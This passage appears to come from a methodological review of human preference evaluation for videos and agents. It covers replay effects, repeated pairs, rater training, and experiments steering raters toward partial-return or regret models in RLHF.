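| "Can't tell" | Which pairs the rater could not judge | Skip anything difficult | The dataset loses its hard pairs |
| Strength of preference | Which clip is better, and by how much | Always choose the strongest answer | Careless votes count more than careful ones |

Raters who take the shortcut of repeating the same absolute rating are fairly easy to detect. In Naderi and Cutler's 2022 validation, ratings from people who gave long runs of identical ratings had a correlation of only 0.29 with laboratory scores, compared with 0.96 for people who passed every check. Part of this gap arose because the first group supplied about six ratings per clip and the second about 104.

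A false tie is harder to detect because a careful rater might also call a close pair a tie. Researchers need gold questions with an obvious winner, since counting left and right choices won't help. They also have to decide how to count ties. Suppose careful raters prefer system A 70 percent of the time, and a fifth of all raters call every pair a tie. If each tie counts as half a win, A's share falls to 66 percent. Dropping the ties restores the 70 percent but also removes any honest ties.

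A "can't tell" answer does less direct harm when researchers delete it, as Christiano and colleagues did, because it creates no false preference. But a rater paid per answer can earn money without supplying any labels by always choosing "can't tell". Asking for a reason, as *TasteRoute* did, makes this shortcut slower.

Strength ratings give careless raters the most influence. If eight raters grade a clip "slightly worse" (−1) and two hurried raters click "much better" (+3), the average is −0.2, almost a tie, whereas a plain vote would be eight to two against the clip. Random order makes such errors cancel out over many pairs, but any one pair can still have a misleading score. Researchers can collect the strengths and check whether the result changes when they count only which clip each rater preferred.

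### When to compare and when to rate

The evidence favours comparisons over ratings for deciding which clip is better when the differences are small. In *Forced choice and ordinal discrete rating assessment of image quality* (1997), observers forced to choose picked the uncompressed image over the compressed one 66.8 percent of the time, while a rating scale was significantly worse at detecting such small differences. Comparison is also safer when raters work on different days or see different mixtures of clips.

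Rating is better for quickly surveying many systems with large differences between them, especially if researchers need to know whether any of them is good enough to use. It can also be closer to ordinary viewing. *Perceptual Visual Quality Assessment* (2025) points out that showing people a reference can make them more sensitive to damage but does not match how they normally watch video.

Ratings can be very consistent when the standard is clear. The ten experts recruited by Zhou and colleagues had a weighted kappa of 0.91 when they scored written text in videos, about the same as the 0.85 to 0.93 for the qualities they judged by comparison. Their kappa was only 0.32 when they scored musical pitch, which almost every generator got wrong. The experts scored some qualities and compared videos on others, so these figures can't show which format is better.

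*Strategy for Boosting Pair Comparison and Improving Quality Assessment Accuracy* (2020) combines absolute ratings with pair comparisons to get more accurate scores. A team evaluating 20 video generators, for example, could rate them all first, discard the clearly bad ones, and spend the rest of its budget comparing those with similar scores.

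## What repeated viewing does to judgements

Raters often see the same footage more than once. Someone comparing two Hopper clips may replay them before pressing a key, which can change what they notice. The same pair may come back an hour later as a consistency check, and the rater can recall their earlier answer. After a few hundred pairs, the rater has also seen the same robot do much the same thing many times, and this familiarity can change where they look.

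### Replaying a clip before answering

Replaying a clip helps when a rater has missed something. Suppose a robot stumbles for a few frames, and a rater has a 60 percent chance of noticing it on each viewing. If the viewings are independent, the chance that the rater has noticed the stumble rises to 84 percent after two viewings and 94 percent after three.

Replaying a clip helps the rater notice faults, but replaying only one of the two biases the comparison. Suppose the robots in both clips stumble equally badly, and the rater watches the left-hand clip twice and the right-hand clip once. The rater then notices only the left-hand robot's stumble on 34 percent of such pairs, and only the right-hand robot's on 10 percent. If the rater picks the robot that seemed not to stumble and guesses on the remaining pairs, they choose the right-hand clip 62 percent of the time. Replacing separate replay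 controls with one button that replays both clips together avoids this problem.

Replay can also change how people interpret an action they saw clearly the first time. In *Once and Again*, Donnelly, Ryan and Nelson (2024) ran nine experiments with 10,412 US adults and found that rewatching made recorded behaviour seem more rehearsed and less spontaneous. They think viewers partly confuse seeing an action again with the person doing it again. Repeating a dance with exactly the same movements, for example, would take practice.

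Donnelly (2022) reports an earlier and slightly different set of ten experiments in a dissertation also called *Once and Again*. In one, 292 people watched four TikTok dance clips of 7 to 10 seconds. Half saw dancer A three times and dancer B once, and the other half saw the reverse, with other clips in between. Everyone then rated both dancers from 1 to 7. Several other experiments used nearly the same design. The effect size in the table is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation of the ratings.

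| Recording | Judgement | Average after one viewing | Average after three | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditions for a reality show | How much the person rehearsed | 4.66 | 5.26 | 0.36 |
| TikTok dances | How much the dancer practised | 5.18 | 5.86 | 0.47 |
| TikTok dances | How skilled the dancer is | 4.50 | 4.87 | 0.27 |
| Public apologies by company heads | How much the speaker prepared | 5.16 | 5.41 | 0.15 |
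| People unpacking a product | How genuine the reaction is | 4.40 | 3.95 | −0.21 |
| Surprised participants in an experiment | How genuine the reaction is | 4.36 | 4.09 | −0.13 |

The skill ratings are the most relevant to paired clips, because researchers often ask which of two agents performed better. The published test result implies that the difference between one person's two skill ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. If two dancers were equally good and people chose the one they had rated higher, they would choose the dancer they had seen three times roughly 60 percent of the time. Replaying one clip more than the other could help it by making the performer look skilled, or hurt it by exposing a fault.

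Donnelly also checked whether replay was simply making people more accurate. The surprised participants in the last row were watching videos they had never seen before and had no reason to fake a reaction, yet viewers found them less genuine after three viewings. In an experiment with recorded laughter, people who heard a real laugh six times rated its genuineness at 4.19, while those who heard it once rated it at 4.70. Fake laughs scored about 3.1 either way. Repetition therefore made listeners worse at telling real laughs from fake ones, shrinking the gap in ratings from 1.61 points to 1.04. However, the experiment used only four laughs, and repetition moved the ratings of the two fake ones in opposite directions.

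In another case, replay made judgements more accurate. APS's *Rewatching Videos of People Shifts How We Judge Them, Study Indicates*, the journal publisher's summary of the 2024 paper, describes an experiment with a three-second clip from a police television show. An officer falsely tells a woman that her husband is dead, and she sobs. Viewers who watched the clip three times were more likely to think, correctly, that she was guilty. She had tried to have her husband killed. Replay seems to make an emotion look staged whether or not it is, so it improves accuracy only when the emotion is staged.

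One extra viewing may be enough to make an actor's line seem more scripted. Donnelly showed 2,847 people a two-second clip of improvised theatre between one and six times in a row, then asked them to rate the actor's line from 1 (scripted) to 7 (improvised). The average rating was 4.14 after one viewing and 3.79 after two. After three to six viewings it stayed between 3.58 and 3.87, and the five groups who saw the clip more than once did not differ significantly from one another.

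A page that loops its clips repeats them whether or not the rater asks. By the time voting opened in *WorldJen*, a five-second clip had played twice, but an eight-second Veo clip had played only one and a quarter times. Raters had therefore seen the shorter clip more times in every pair that included Veo.

All of these experiments used recordings of people, and participants rated each recording separately instead of choosing between two. The effect may be weaker for robots, since few viewers would expect them to be spontaneous. It seems more likely to matter for animated gestures or generated videos of people, where raters judge how natural someone looks. A Minecraft player's lucky jump might also look deliberate on a second viewing.

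Reminding people how many times they have watched a clip may reduce the effect. In the Chicago Booth interview *Rewatching Videos Can Lead to the Replay Illusion*, Donnelly explains that, before judging the woman, half of the people who saw the police clip had to report how many times they had watched it. This reduced the effect and in some cases removed it. Researchers could add the same question to a random sample of pairs and see whether the votes change.

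### When the same pair comes back

A rater who gives the same answer when a clip or pair returns may have made the same judgement again, or may remember the first answer. *AGH/NTIA* (Pinson and Janowski, 2014) describes a test designed partly to study how people rate the same video repeatedly. In a simulated living room, 28 people rated eight-second videos one at a time, over three sessions totalling about an hour. Each person gave 240 ratings to 110 different clips. Ten clips appeared six times, 40 appeared three times, and 60 appeared once.

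Pinson and Janowski worried that participants would memorise the repeated clips and work out the purpose of the test, so they mixed in a variety of other scenes. One participant, a video-quality expert, knew the purpose and tried to repeat every earlier score exactly. This person's scores could show roughly how consistent someone can be when they try. Two others received deliberately wrong instructions to rate the content as well as the picture quality, so researchers could test whether screening methods would catch them.

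The time between repeats also matters. One of the two fixed orders that participants followed showed the same clip twice in a row during the second session. Matching scores there are poor evidence of a stable judgement, because hardly anyone would have forgotten the first score. A match between the first and third sessions is better evidence. At the end, Pinson and Janowski asked participants whether they had tried to give a clip the same score just because it resembled an earlier one.

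Janowski and Pinson conclude that one person who rates each clip several times can, to some extent, replace several people who each rate it once, because a person's scores vary even for the same clip. But the repeated scores all reflect one person's tastes, and the later ones add little if they copy the first.

Crowd studies usually have room for only a few repeats per person. Sinno and Bovik (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Perceptual Video Quality*, had 4,776 Mechanical Turk workers rate ten-second videos on a slider from "bad" to "excellent". After a short training round, each worker rated 43 videos, including four repeats. The page hid the playback controls, so workers who didn't tamper with it saw a video once for each rating.

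Sinno and Bovik counted a repeat as consistent if the two scores differed by less than 18 points, the average standard deviation of different people's scores for the same video. About 99 percent of workers were consistent at least half the time. That standard is easy to meet. On a 100-point slider, two random scores would be less than 18 points apart about a third of the time. About 40 percent of people who answered at random would therefore pass on at least two of four videos, and someone who always moved the slider to the middle would pass on all four.

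Still, if 60 percent of random raters would fail and only 1 percent of workers did, then probably fewer than 2 percent of the workers were answering at random. Sinno and Bovik compared only viewings without stalls, since a video that freezes on one viewing may deserve a lower score. Some workers mentioned in the comments that videos had repeated, so at least a few could have answered from memory.

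The typical change between a rater's first and second scores is more informative than a pass rate. In *StableVQA*, Kou, Jia and colleagues (2023) had 34 crowdsourced volunteers score how steady the camera was in 1,952 videos, from 0 to 100. They repeated five videos, and a person's two scores for the same video typically differed by about 8 points. If these errors are random, a typical rater would put two clips with true scores 5 points apart in the wrong order about a quarter of the time.

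*VQ-Jarvis* repeated whole pairs, which directly measures how consistent a rater's choices are. The arithmetic is the same as for agreement between two equally accurate raters. If ties are not allowed, a rater who picks their usual favourite 80 percent of the time should give matching answers on 68 percent of the repeated pairs.

Memory can make this figure too high. If a rater remembers and repeats their earlier answer on 30 percent of the pairs, the figure rises to 78 percent, although the underlying judgements are no more stable.

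Researchers can test whether raters remember their earlier answers by varying the gap between repeats. If answers match much more often after five minutes than after a day, memory probably explains some of the difference, although raters' standards may also have changed overnight. Researchers can also ask raters, after the second answer, whether they recognised the pair. Swapping the sides can reveal that a rater remembers pressing the left key, but not that a rater remembers choosing the video with the red car. Two clips of Hopper are probably much harder to remember than two waterfalls in Minecraft, so a gap that is long enough for one task may be too short for another.

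### Familiar scenes

Raters who never see the same pair twice may still see the same content many times. Pinson and Janowski point out that a conventional video-quality test can show the same scene up to 25 times, with different kinds or amounts of damage. In interviews after such tests, some participants said they had stopped watching the whole picture and judged only one part, such as the swirling black lines of a sheep in a well-known test video. This probably makes their scores more consistent, but the scores may no longer reflect how good the whole video looks.

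The same habit could help or harm judgements of agents. A rater who has learned to watch Hopper's foot will probably catch more falls, but may miss a new fault elsewhere on the robot.

To reduce this problem, Pinson and Janowski tried replacing each repeated scene with a set of similar ones, such as 15 short extracts from one flamenco performance, or with a set of unrelated scenes that were about equally hard to compress. Both approaches keep participants from memorising a scene, but a codec may then score better just because it got an easier clip. Paired comparison mostly avoids this, because researchers can show the same scene on both sides and use a different scene for the next pair.

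When raters compare every possible pair, they see each video many times. In *WorldJen*, each video belonged to five pairs, so anyone who judged every pair saw every video five times. By the fifth time, a rater may have already decided that a video is "the good one" and vote for it without looking closely. The rater's choices would then be more consistent with a single ranking than five fresh judgements would be.

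In a 2023 laboratory experiment, 23 students rated 60 ten-second videos (12 scenes at five levels of quality) three times each, in random order. Average ratings for the best-quality videos fell significantly between the first and third viewings. Changes at the other four levels, including a rise at the second-worst, were not significant.

One significant result out of five is fairly weak evidence. If repetition had no effect, five independent tests at the usual 5 percent level would produce at least one significant result 23 percent of the time. The third viewing of a video also comes later in the session than the first, so tiredness could have lowered the ratings. Another 12 students rated 170 videos once each, but they still saw each scene five times, at different quality levels.

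If good videos do lose some of their appeal with repeated viewing, this should distort comparisons less than ratings, as long as the rater knows both clips equally well. But if researchers add a new generator to an old test and bring back the same raters, they will have already seen every clip except the new generator's. That could give the new generator an advantage unrelated to quality.

### The influence of earlier clips

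The students also gave the best-quality videos higher ratings right after another excellent video than right after a very poor one. Many people would expect the opposite, that a good video looks even better after a bad one.

Seufert and Hoßfeld (2016), in *One shot crowdtesting*, looked for similar effects among crowd workers. Each worker rated five videos with different content, in random order and at randomly chosen bitrates. The researchers used each worker's first rating, which could not depend on any earlier video in the test, as a stand-in for a single-video test, and compared these first ratings with all 1,445 ratings. If the two sets gave the same results, researchers could ask each worker for a single rating and avoid the influence of earlier clips.

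None of the differences between the first ratings and the full set was statistically significant, although first ratings were visibly lower for one of the five videos. The quality of the first video and that of the preceding video also had no significant effect. But the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The first ratings were spread over 25 combinations of video and bitrate, an average of about 12 per combination. With a typical standard deviation of 1 point, the mean of 12 ratings is uncertain by about 0.6 points in either direction. The first ratings were also part of the full set, which makes the two sets look more alike.

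Five videos are also too few to show how judgements change over a long session, such as the 700 comparisons that Christiano and colleagues collected for one robot. Pinson and Janowski designed a stronger test of order. In each session, one group began with four fairly good clips followed by four fairly poor ones, and the other group began with the poor ones. If the two groups later scored the same clips differently, the order would be a likely cause. In a crowd study, researchers can spread gold questions evenly over the session and check whether raters get better at them with practice or worse as they tire.

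### What replay logs can and can't show

A study that allows replay should record how many times each clip played in full and which parts the rater replayed or skipped. It should distinguish automatic loops from replays the rater requested, and note any stalls, since a rater may replay a clip only because it froze. It should also record the time of the vote and how often the rater had already seen each clip in other pairs.

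Even a complete log can't show whether the rater was looking at the screen or why they pressed replay. Pinson and Janowski asked participants how often and why they had used replay, and how it had affected their judgements. Raters may not know the effect, but they can say whether they replayed a clip to check a detail or because they had been distracted.

It is harder to tell from a log whether replay helped, because raters choose which pairs to replay. Suppose a rater judges 80 easy pairs after one viewing and gets 95 percent of them right. The rater replays the other 20, which are hard, and gets 70 percent right instead of the 60 percent they would have got after one viewing. The log shows 95 percent accuracy without replay and 70 percent with it, so replay looks harmful, even though it raised the rater's overall accuracy from 88 to 90 percent.

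Replaying can also seem more helpful than it is. If careful raters replay more often than careless ones, their answers will be better even if the extra viewing does nothing. Comparing judgements only within the same rater removes this problem, but it does not account for some pairs being harder than others.

Researchers can solve both problems by assigning the number of viewings at random. The page could play both clips once for half of the pairs and twice for the other half, with no replay button, and then let raters vote. Comparing the two halves' error rates on pairs with known answers would show whether the second viewing improves accuracy.

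Researchers who want to keep replay optional can estimate its effect by showing a reminder about the replay button on a random half of the pairs. Suppose the reminder raises the share of pairs that raters replay from 30 to 50 percent, and their accuracy from 80 to 81 percent. Provided the reminder didn't also make raters more careful, the one-point gain comes from the extra 20 percent of pairs they replayed, so replay improved accuracy on those pairs by about 5 points. Reliably detecting a one-point overall difference would take about 25,000 answers in each half, so researchers with only a few thousand answers would do better to set the number of viewings themselves.

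## Experiments on question wording, instructions and training

A rater who has watched both clips carefully still has to decide what "better" means. Researchers can influence that decision through the wording of the question, written instructions, or practice beforehand.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested several of these methods in randomised experiments. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains an agent using people's judgements.) A reward model trained on honest answers can still be wrong if it is based on a false assumption about how raters reached them. Other researchers had looked for formulas that describe people better, while Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people to answer the way a given formula assumes.

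### Three ways to judge the same path

The main example is a vehicle on a grid. It loses a point for every move, gains a point for every coin, and gains 50 points for reaching a goal, which ends the trip. In one pair of paths, one vehicle has scored more so far, but the other has made the best possible moves.

Suppose, for example, that both vehicles start five moves from the goal and can collect each coin only once. The left vehicle drives three moves away from the goal and picks up two coins, while the right vehicle drives three moves towards it and finds none.

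Partial return is the sum of the rewards within a clip. The left vehicle's partial return is −1 and the right vehicle's is −3, so a rater who judges by partial return chooses left. Christiano and colleagues assumed in their reward model that raters judge this way.

Regret measures how many points a vehicle lost by not making the best moves. From the starting point, the best possible final score is 45 (50 points minus five moves). The vehicle on the right can still reach 45, so its regret is 0. The vehicle on the left is now eight moves away and can finish with at most 41, so its regret is 4. A rater who judges by regret chooses the vehicle on the right.

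Change in expected return is the best expected final score at the end of the clip minus the best expected final score at the start. This is 0 for the right vehicle and −4 for the left one, so the rater again chooses the vehicle on the right. When the result of every move is certain, change in expected return is always regret with the sign reversed, so the two measures give the same answer.

Regret and change in expected return can differ when luck is involved. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues illustrate this with tunnels that send the vehicle to a random exit, where it may hit a sheep, lose 50 points and end the trip. For example, a vehicle ten moves from the goal, with a best expected score of 40, might enter a tunnel with two equally likely exits, one a single move from the goal and the other occupied by the sheep. Including the point lost for the move, its expected score is −1.5, so its regret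 is 41.5 wherever it comes out. But if it comes out near the goal, its expected final score rises to 48, a change of +8. A vehicle that drives sensibly along the road scores 0 on both measures, so it ranks above the lucky vehicle on regret but below it on change in expected return.

For any clip, regret adds up the following quantity over all the moves:

best expected score before the move − best expected score after choosing that move

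All three models put the difference between the two clips into the same curve as Bradley-Terry. They differ only in which quantity they compare.

### Showing, teaching and asking

Raters first learned the rules of a similar delivery game by playing it, so the researchers knew how many points each event was worth. They then compared short paths, usually of three moves. In each experiment, the researchers randomly assigned raters to a control group or to a group they tried to steer towards one of the models.

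In the first experiment, the page showed some raters each path's partial return and others its regret, without telling them to use it. The raters were Mechanical Turk workers, and each judged 35 to 50 pairs. This only tested whether people can be influenced at all, because researchers who could calculate these numbers would already know the reward and wouldn't need raters.

The second experiment taught Prolific workers to calculate one of the quantities. They calculated it for several example paths, then practised on three sets of six pairs, with feedback on the last two sets. The researchers also told them how not to judge. For example, they told people learning partial return to ignore whether a path might lead to a higher score later. Everyone then judged 50 pairs without help.

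A follow-up gave the same lessons but tested people on a different game with different rewards, in which a spaceship had to reach Earth. Two further experiments changed only the question, one in the delivery game and one in a version with random tunnels. The table shows how often raters chose the path the model ranked higher.

| Experiment | Target | Raters (steered / control) | Match in control group | Match in steered group |
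|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Teaching | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Teaching, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Question only | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |
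| Question only, random tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% |

Without any steering, raters' answers matched regret more often than partial return, by 7 to 15 percentage points, in all four experiments that measured both. People apparently consider where a path is heading. That is a problem for the many reward models that assume people judge only by what has already happened, but it also leaves less room to steer people towards regret.

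The smaller changes could easily be due to chance. The paper's significance tests treat answers as independent, although 50 answers from one person all reflect that person's habits. If the rate at which people match the model has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points within each group, the difference between two groups of ten has a standard error of about 4.5 points. The 22-point effect of teaching partial return would then be nearly five standard errors, and the 7-point effect of teaching regret about one and a half.

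The teaching experiment also changed both the teaching and the question wording. After the lessons, the partial-return group answered the question "which path has the highest score so far?", while the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Some of the 22 points may therefore come from the wording.

The wording of the question alone can substantially affect people's preferences. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" raised the match between their preferences and partial return by about 10 points. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not bring their preferences closer to regret, perhaps because many people were already judging that way.

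In the game with tunnels, neither new question significantly moved answers towards its target. "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to favour change in expected return, but it made answers fit regret significantly better by a measure that allows for random errors. The researchers had chosen the wording for the original delivery game by voting among themselves. That seems a reasonable way to find candidates, but the results show why wording should also be piloted with real raters.

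The lessons about regret also failed to carry over to the spaceship game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that people were tired from learning regret and then a second game. The people who had learned regret did find it harder to focus than those who had learned partial return, but they rated the difficulty only 2.4 on average, on a scale from 1 ("very easy") to 7 ("very difficult"). The control group's preferences already matched regret closely, which may be as good an explanation.

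Teaching also costs more. Sessions with lessons took about twice as long, so the researchers paid each person $7.50 instead of $3.75. A project could hire twice as many untrained raters for the same money. Many people also misunderstood the game despite the introduction. The researchers excluded 19 of 49 people from the teaching experiment and 33 of 60 from the first wording experiment, because they did poorly on a comprehension test or preferred a path that ended at the sheep to one that didn't.

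### Did the reward models improve?

The researchers then trained reward models on the answers and checked how often an agent using them played nearly perfectly. Showing people the numbers usually helped, as did teaching them about regret. Changing the question helped in the ordinary delivery game but gave mixed results in the version with tunnels.

Reward models trained on answers from people who had learned partial return did poorly, even though those people had followed the rule well. The problem was probably the set of pairs. When both paths have three moves, adding 2 points to the reward for every move adds 6 points to each total and leaves the difference unchanged, so the answers don't show whether a move loses a point or earns one. An agent that earns a point for each move can raise its total by continuing to drive and never reaching the goal.

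Pairs in which one vehicle reaches the goal early can settle this, because the two paths then have different numbers of moves. The researchers deliberately included such pairs in the first experiment, but in the teaching experiment they used mostly random paths, to be more realistic. When they added 50 pairs with early finishes and synthetic labels, the partial-return reward models improved for every group. Better answers from raters could not have made up for the missing pairs. The problem matters less in tasks without early endings, such as the robot tasks from which Christiano and colleagues removed them.

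Two other results complicate the idea that people's answers should match the reward model's assumptions. A reward model that assumed partial return did well on answers from people who had learned regret. In the spaceship game, agents trained on the regret group's answers did better than agents trained on the control group's, although the two groups' answers matched regret equally often. Either the lessons improved the answers in a way the table doesn't show, or some of these improvements are due to chance.

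### Definitions and examples for generated video

In these games, the researchers knew how many points each event was worth. Researchers who compare video generators have no such point values, so their training for raters usually consists of definitions and examples instead. Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of training on annotators recruited for their laboratory. Only eight of the 89 earlier papers they surveyed reported training such annotators.

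Untrained annotators saw only a one-sentence question, such as which video had more natural and smooth motion. For each question, trained annotators also received two or three points to consider, each with an example and an explanation of the right answer. For motion, the points were whether movement was fluid and obeyed the laws of physics, and whether there was enough of it.

The table shows Krippendorff's alpha (agreement beyond chance) among the laboratory annotators, and between them and workers on Mechanical Turk.

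| Question | Among untrained | Among trained | Untrained with Turk workers | Trained with Turk workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video quality | 0.224 | 0.339 | 0.185 | 0.411 |
| Consistency over time | 0.178 | 0.288 | 0.131 | 0.340 |
| Motion | 0.164 | 0.321 | 0.088 | 0.338 |
| Match with the prompt | 0.145 | 0.236 | 0.069 | 0.327 |
| Ethics | 0.055 | 0.107 | −0.057 | 0.100 |
| Personal preference | 0.195 | 0.284 | 0.167 | 0.281 |

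Agreement rose on every question but remained modest. If annotators had only two answers and used them equally often, an increase from 0.224 to 0.339 would mean that the share of pairs on which two people agreed rose from 61 to 67 percent.

Each condition had only five laboratory annotators, and Zhang and colleagues do not report assigning them at random. The trained five may have been more alike to begin with if they were different people from the other five, and if they were the same people, they had already practised on the videos. The improvement on all six questions makes chance a less likely explanation, but the six results are not independent because the same few annotators answered every question.

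The Turk workers had no connection to the laboratory, but they had received the same definitions and examples, so the comparison with them isn't a fully independent check. Higher agreement between two groups who have studied the same guide shows that the guide helps people judge alike, but not that it describes good video correctly.

*WBench* (2026), a benchmark for generated video that responds to a user's actions, gives raters a short checklist for each question of what to focus on, what to ignore, and which video to prefer. The page shows only the background information relevant to that question. This should make raters less likely to choose a video for its sharper picture when the question is about something else, such as whether the camera moved in the requested direction.

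Raters for *WBench* must also get at least 16 of 20 practice comparisons right. Someone guessing between two answers has about a 1 in 170 chance of passing, so the test is good at keeping out people who aren't paying attention. It also excludes attentive people who disagree with the researchers about what makes a video better.

### Examples and a filter on a driving task

Yuan and colleagues tested three levels of support on a simulated driving task in which a car turns left across traffic. Experts first labelled 300 segments. Crowd workers then labelled segments with only a task description, with the description and the five worked examples, or with the description, the examples and the filter. The filter discarded work that matched the experts' answers too rarely. Each addition improved accuracy significantly, and workers with the description, examples and filter agreed with the experts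 98 percent of the time.

The examples can make workers better at the task, but the filter mostly changes whose answers are kept. For example, if half of the workers agree with the experts on 95 percent of pairs and the other half on 65 percent, overall agreement is 80 percent. Removing the weaker half raises this to 95 percent, even though no worker has improved.

The result is even more circular if the same pairs serve both to filter workers and to measure their accuracy. Suppose every worker has an 80 percent chance of agreeing with the experts on any pair, and the filter keeps those who agree on at least nine of ten test pairs. The workers who pass will average 93 percent on those ten pairs through luck, but only 80 percent on other pairs. Yuan and colleagues don't say whether they used separate pairs to measure accuracy.

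Filtering is still useful if the experts' standard is the right one, and a project that needs many labels may reasonably pay for some it throws away. But the researchers had also written the rules and explained the examples, so the 98 percent figure measures how faithfully the remaining workers applied those rules. It is not evidence that the rules describe good driving, or an estimate of how accurate an unfiltered crowd would be.

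### A quiz and running feedback

Researchers can also correct raters as they work. Rahul, Sethuraman and colleagues tested this at Amazon Prime Video with 80 people in a laboratory (*Transforming Video Subjective Testing with Training, Engagement, and Real-Time Feedback*, 2026). Participants judged 60 pairs of compressed videos on large televisions, choosing one or saying that the two looked similar.

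One group began without training. The other two watched a one-minute video about compression damage and took a quiz that included an explanation of each answer and a suggestion to watch the pair again. One of these groups also saw a running attention score during the main test. The score went up or down after each gold question, with larger bonuses for a run of right answers and larger penalties for repeated mistakes.

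| | No training | Quiz only | Quiz and running score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with valid results | 25 | 25 | 27 |
| Average attention score | 145 | 224 | 246 |
| Answers of "similar" | 25% | 8% | 3% |
| Average duration | 29 min | 33 min | 30 min |
| Average replays | 8 | 19 | 9 |

The quiz greatly raised the attention score, but the further gain from showing people their score was not significant (p = 0.292). The paper states that people who took the quiz and saw their score did 157 percent better than the untrained group, but the averages of 246 and 145 give an increase of 70 percent. Neither percentage means much, because the bonus grows with every consecutive right answer. Starting from 100, a run of 20 right answers gives a score of 158 and a run of 34 gives 246.

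The scoring also favoured the trained groups. Ten of the gold questions were pairs with a large difference in bitrate, but the program later added pairs on which trained participants largely agreed. Trained participants would do well on the added pairs because their answers, not the untrained group's, determined which answers counted as right.

The drop in "similar" answers is the clearest effect of the running score, and the difference between the two trained groups was significant. Rahul and colleagues interpret the drop as greater decisiveness, but the quiz's scoring also discouraged "similar" answers. A correct choice earned one point, "similar" earned a quarter of a point, and a wrong choice earned nothing. Someone who saw no difference would average half a point by guessing, twice as much as by answering "similar". The drop may therefore mean that people learned either to see more differences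 or to guess.

The quiz was also fairly easy to pass by guessing. People could qualify after six pairs with a score above 60 percent, which takes four right answers. Someone who guessed on all six would pass about a third of the time, and would otherwise have further chances over the next 14 pairs. Only three people failed, so removing weak participants can't explain much of the trained groups' better results.

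In *Impact of feedback on crowdsourced visual quality assessment with paired comparisons* (2024), Jenadeleh, Heß and colleagues isolated the effect of feedback more cleanly, using still images. Each of 200 Mechanical Turk workers chose the better image in 120 pairs of an original and a compressed copy, once with feedback and once without, in random order. The feedback was a beep and a message saying whether the choice was right. The researchers kept the results of 149 workers.

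Workers were right 68.8 percent of the time with feedback and 68.9 percent without it. Given the uncertainty in these figures, an improvement of more than about 3 percentage points is unlikely. Accuracy didn't rise over the course of the session in either condition. Workers answered slightly faster with feedback, in 2.60 seconds instead of 2.72, and 97 percent said they preferred some form of feedback.

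The comparison is limited because half of the workers had feedback first, and anything they learned could also have helped them in the second part. All workers also received feedback on six training pairs in both conditions. Even so, a strong learning effect should have raised accuracy during the session. Rahul and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that feedback significantly improves reliability, but it showed no such improvement.

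The two studies are easier to reconcile if training mainly teaches people what counts as better. The workers studied by Jenadeleh and colleagues already knew to look for the undamaged original, and many of the differences were close to the limit of what people can see. Telling people that an answer is wrong doesn't improve their eyesight. Some participants in the Amazon study could probably see that two videos differed but didn't know which one the researchers considered better.

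### Whose standard raters apply

According to Rahul and colleagues, ordinary viewers often prefer a slightly compressed video because it shows less film grain than the original. The training quiz counted the video with the higher bitrate as the right answer and treated loss of grain as damage. After this training, quality scores rose more steadily with bitrate, which the paper presents as better data.

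Data from the two groups that took the quiz is better for engineers who want to know how much of the original survives compression. But if Amazon wanted to know which version its customers would enjoy more, the untrained group would be the better guide, because the quiz would have taught the other two groups not to report which version they enjoyed more.

The main objection to training raters is that higher agreement may come from everyone adopting the researchers' definition. In the delivery game experiments, 75.5 percent of answers matched partial return after lessons in partial return, and 75.4 percent matched regret after lessons in regret. The two rules often favour different paths, yet people learned to follow either one about equally well, so following a rule closely does not show that it is the right one.

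People who had learned regret also agreed with their rule more than those who had learned partial return. The average ratings were 6.3 and 4.2, on a scale from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"). Some of the partial return group must have regularly chosen a path they didn't think was better.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how people express their values. In the coin example, most people would probably choose the vehicle heading for the goal. A reward model fitted on the assumption that raters compare partial return would score this vehicle's clip higher, although the vehicle earned fewer points during the clip, and might begin to reward the agent just for being near the goal. Raters who judge the clips by the score so far avoid this error. They still want the vehicle to reach the goal, and an agent trained on accurate rewards will go there.

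This is a good reply for tasks with a specified goal. If researchers want Hopper to travel as far to the right as possible, the contractor's own taste in how a robot moves doesn't matter. The contractor's job is to measure distance, and instructions that improve the measurement help. The same applies to a driving task with written rules, if the rules are good.

The reply depends on separating what people value from how they answer. The researchers could do this in the delivery game because they had given everyone the same list of points. Nobody has such a list for a beautiful dance or a funny cartoon. If a lesson changes which of two dances someone chooses, researchers usually can't tell whether the person is expressing an old preference more clearly or has formed a new one.

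In Zhang and colleagues' study, training raised agreement on video quality and left the ranking of the five generators unchanged, so it seems to have simply reduced noise. The results on matching the prompt are more worrying because the ranking changed. The generator Videocrafter2 fell from second place to last, and Latte rose from fourth to second. The guide told people to check the types and numbers of objects and the visual style. Untrained annotators may have missed errors in these, or they may have cared more about something the guide left out, such as whether the right action took place.

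The order also changed when people were asked which video they personally preferred. Latte rose from last place to third, and Videocrafter2 fell from third to last. The guide told people to consider originality, emotional and intellectual value, and the other five criteria as well as their own preference. A prospective customer who wants to know which generator people like has little reason to trust the trained annotators more, even though they agreed with one another more often.

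A single sentence of advice can have a similar effect. *LiveSVG* asked Mechanical Turk workers which of two short animations was better overall, but first advised them to generally prefer complex, meaningful motion to an almost static picture, even if the moving version had small flaws. The advice is sensible, because a method that produces barely any motion has not done most of the task. But a reader who sees only that workers "preferred" one method overall would not know that the workers were told how to weigh movement against flaws. The advice also favours the paper's own method if that method tends to produce more movement than its rivals.

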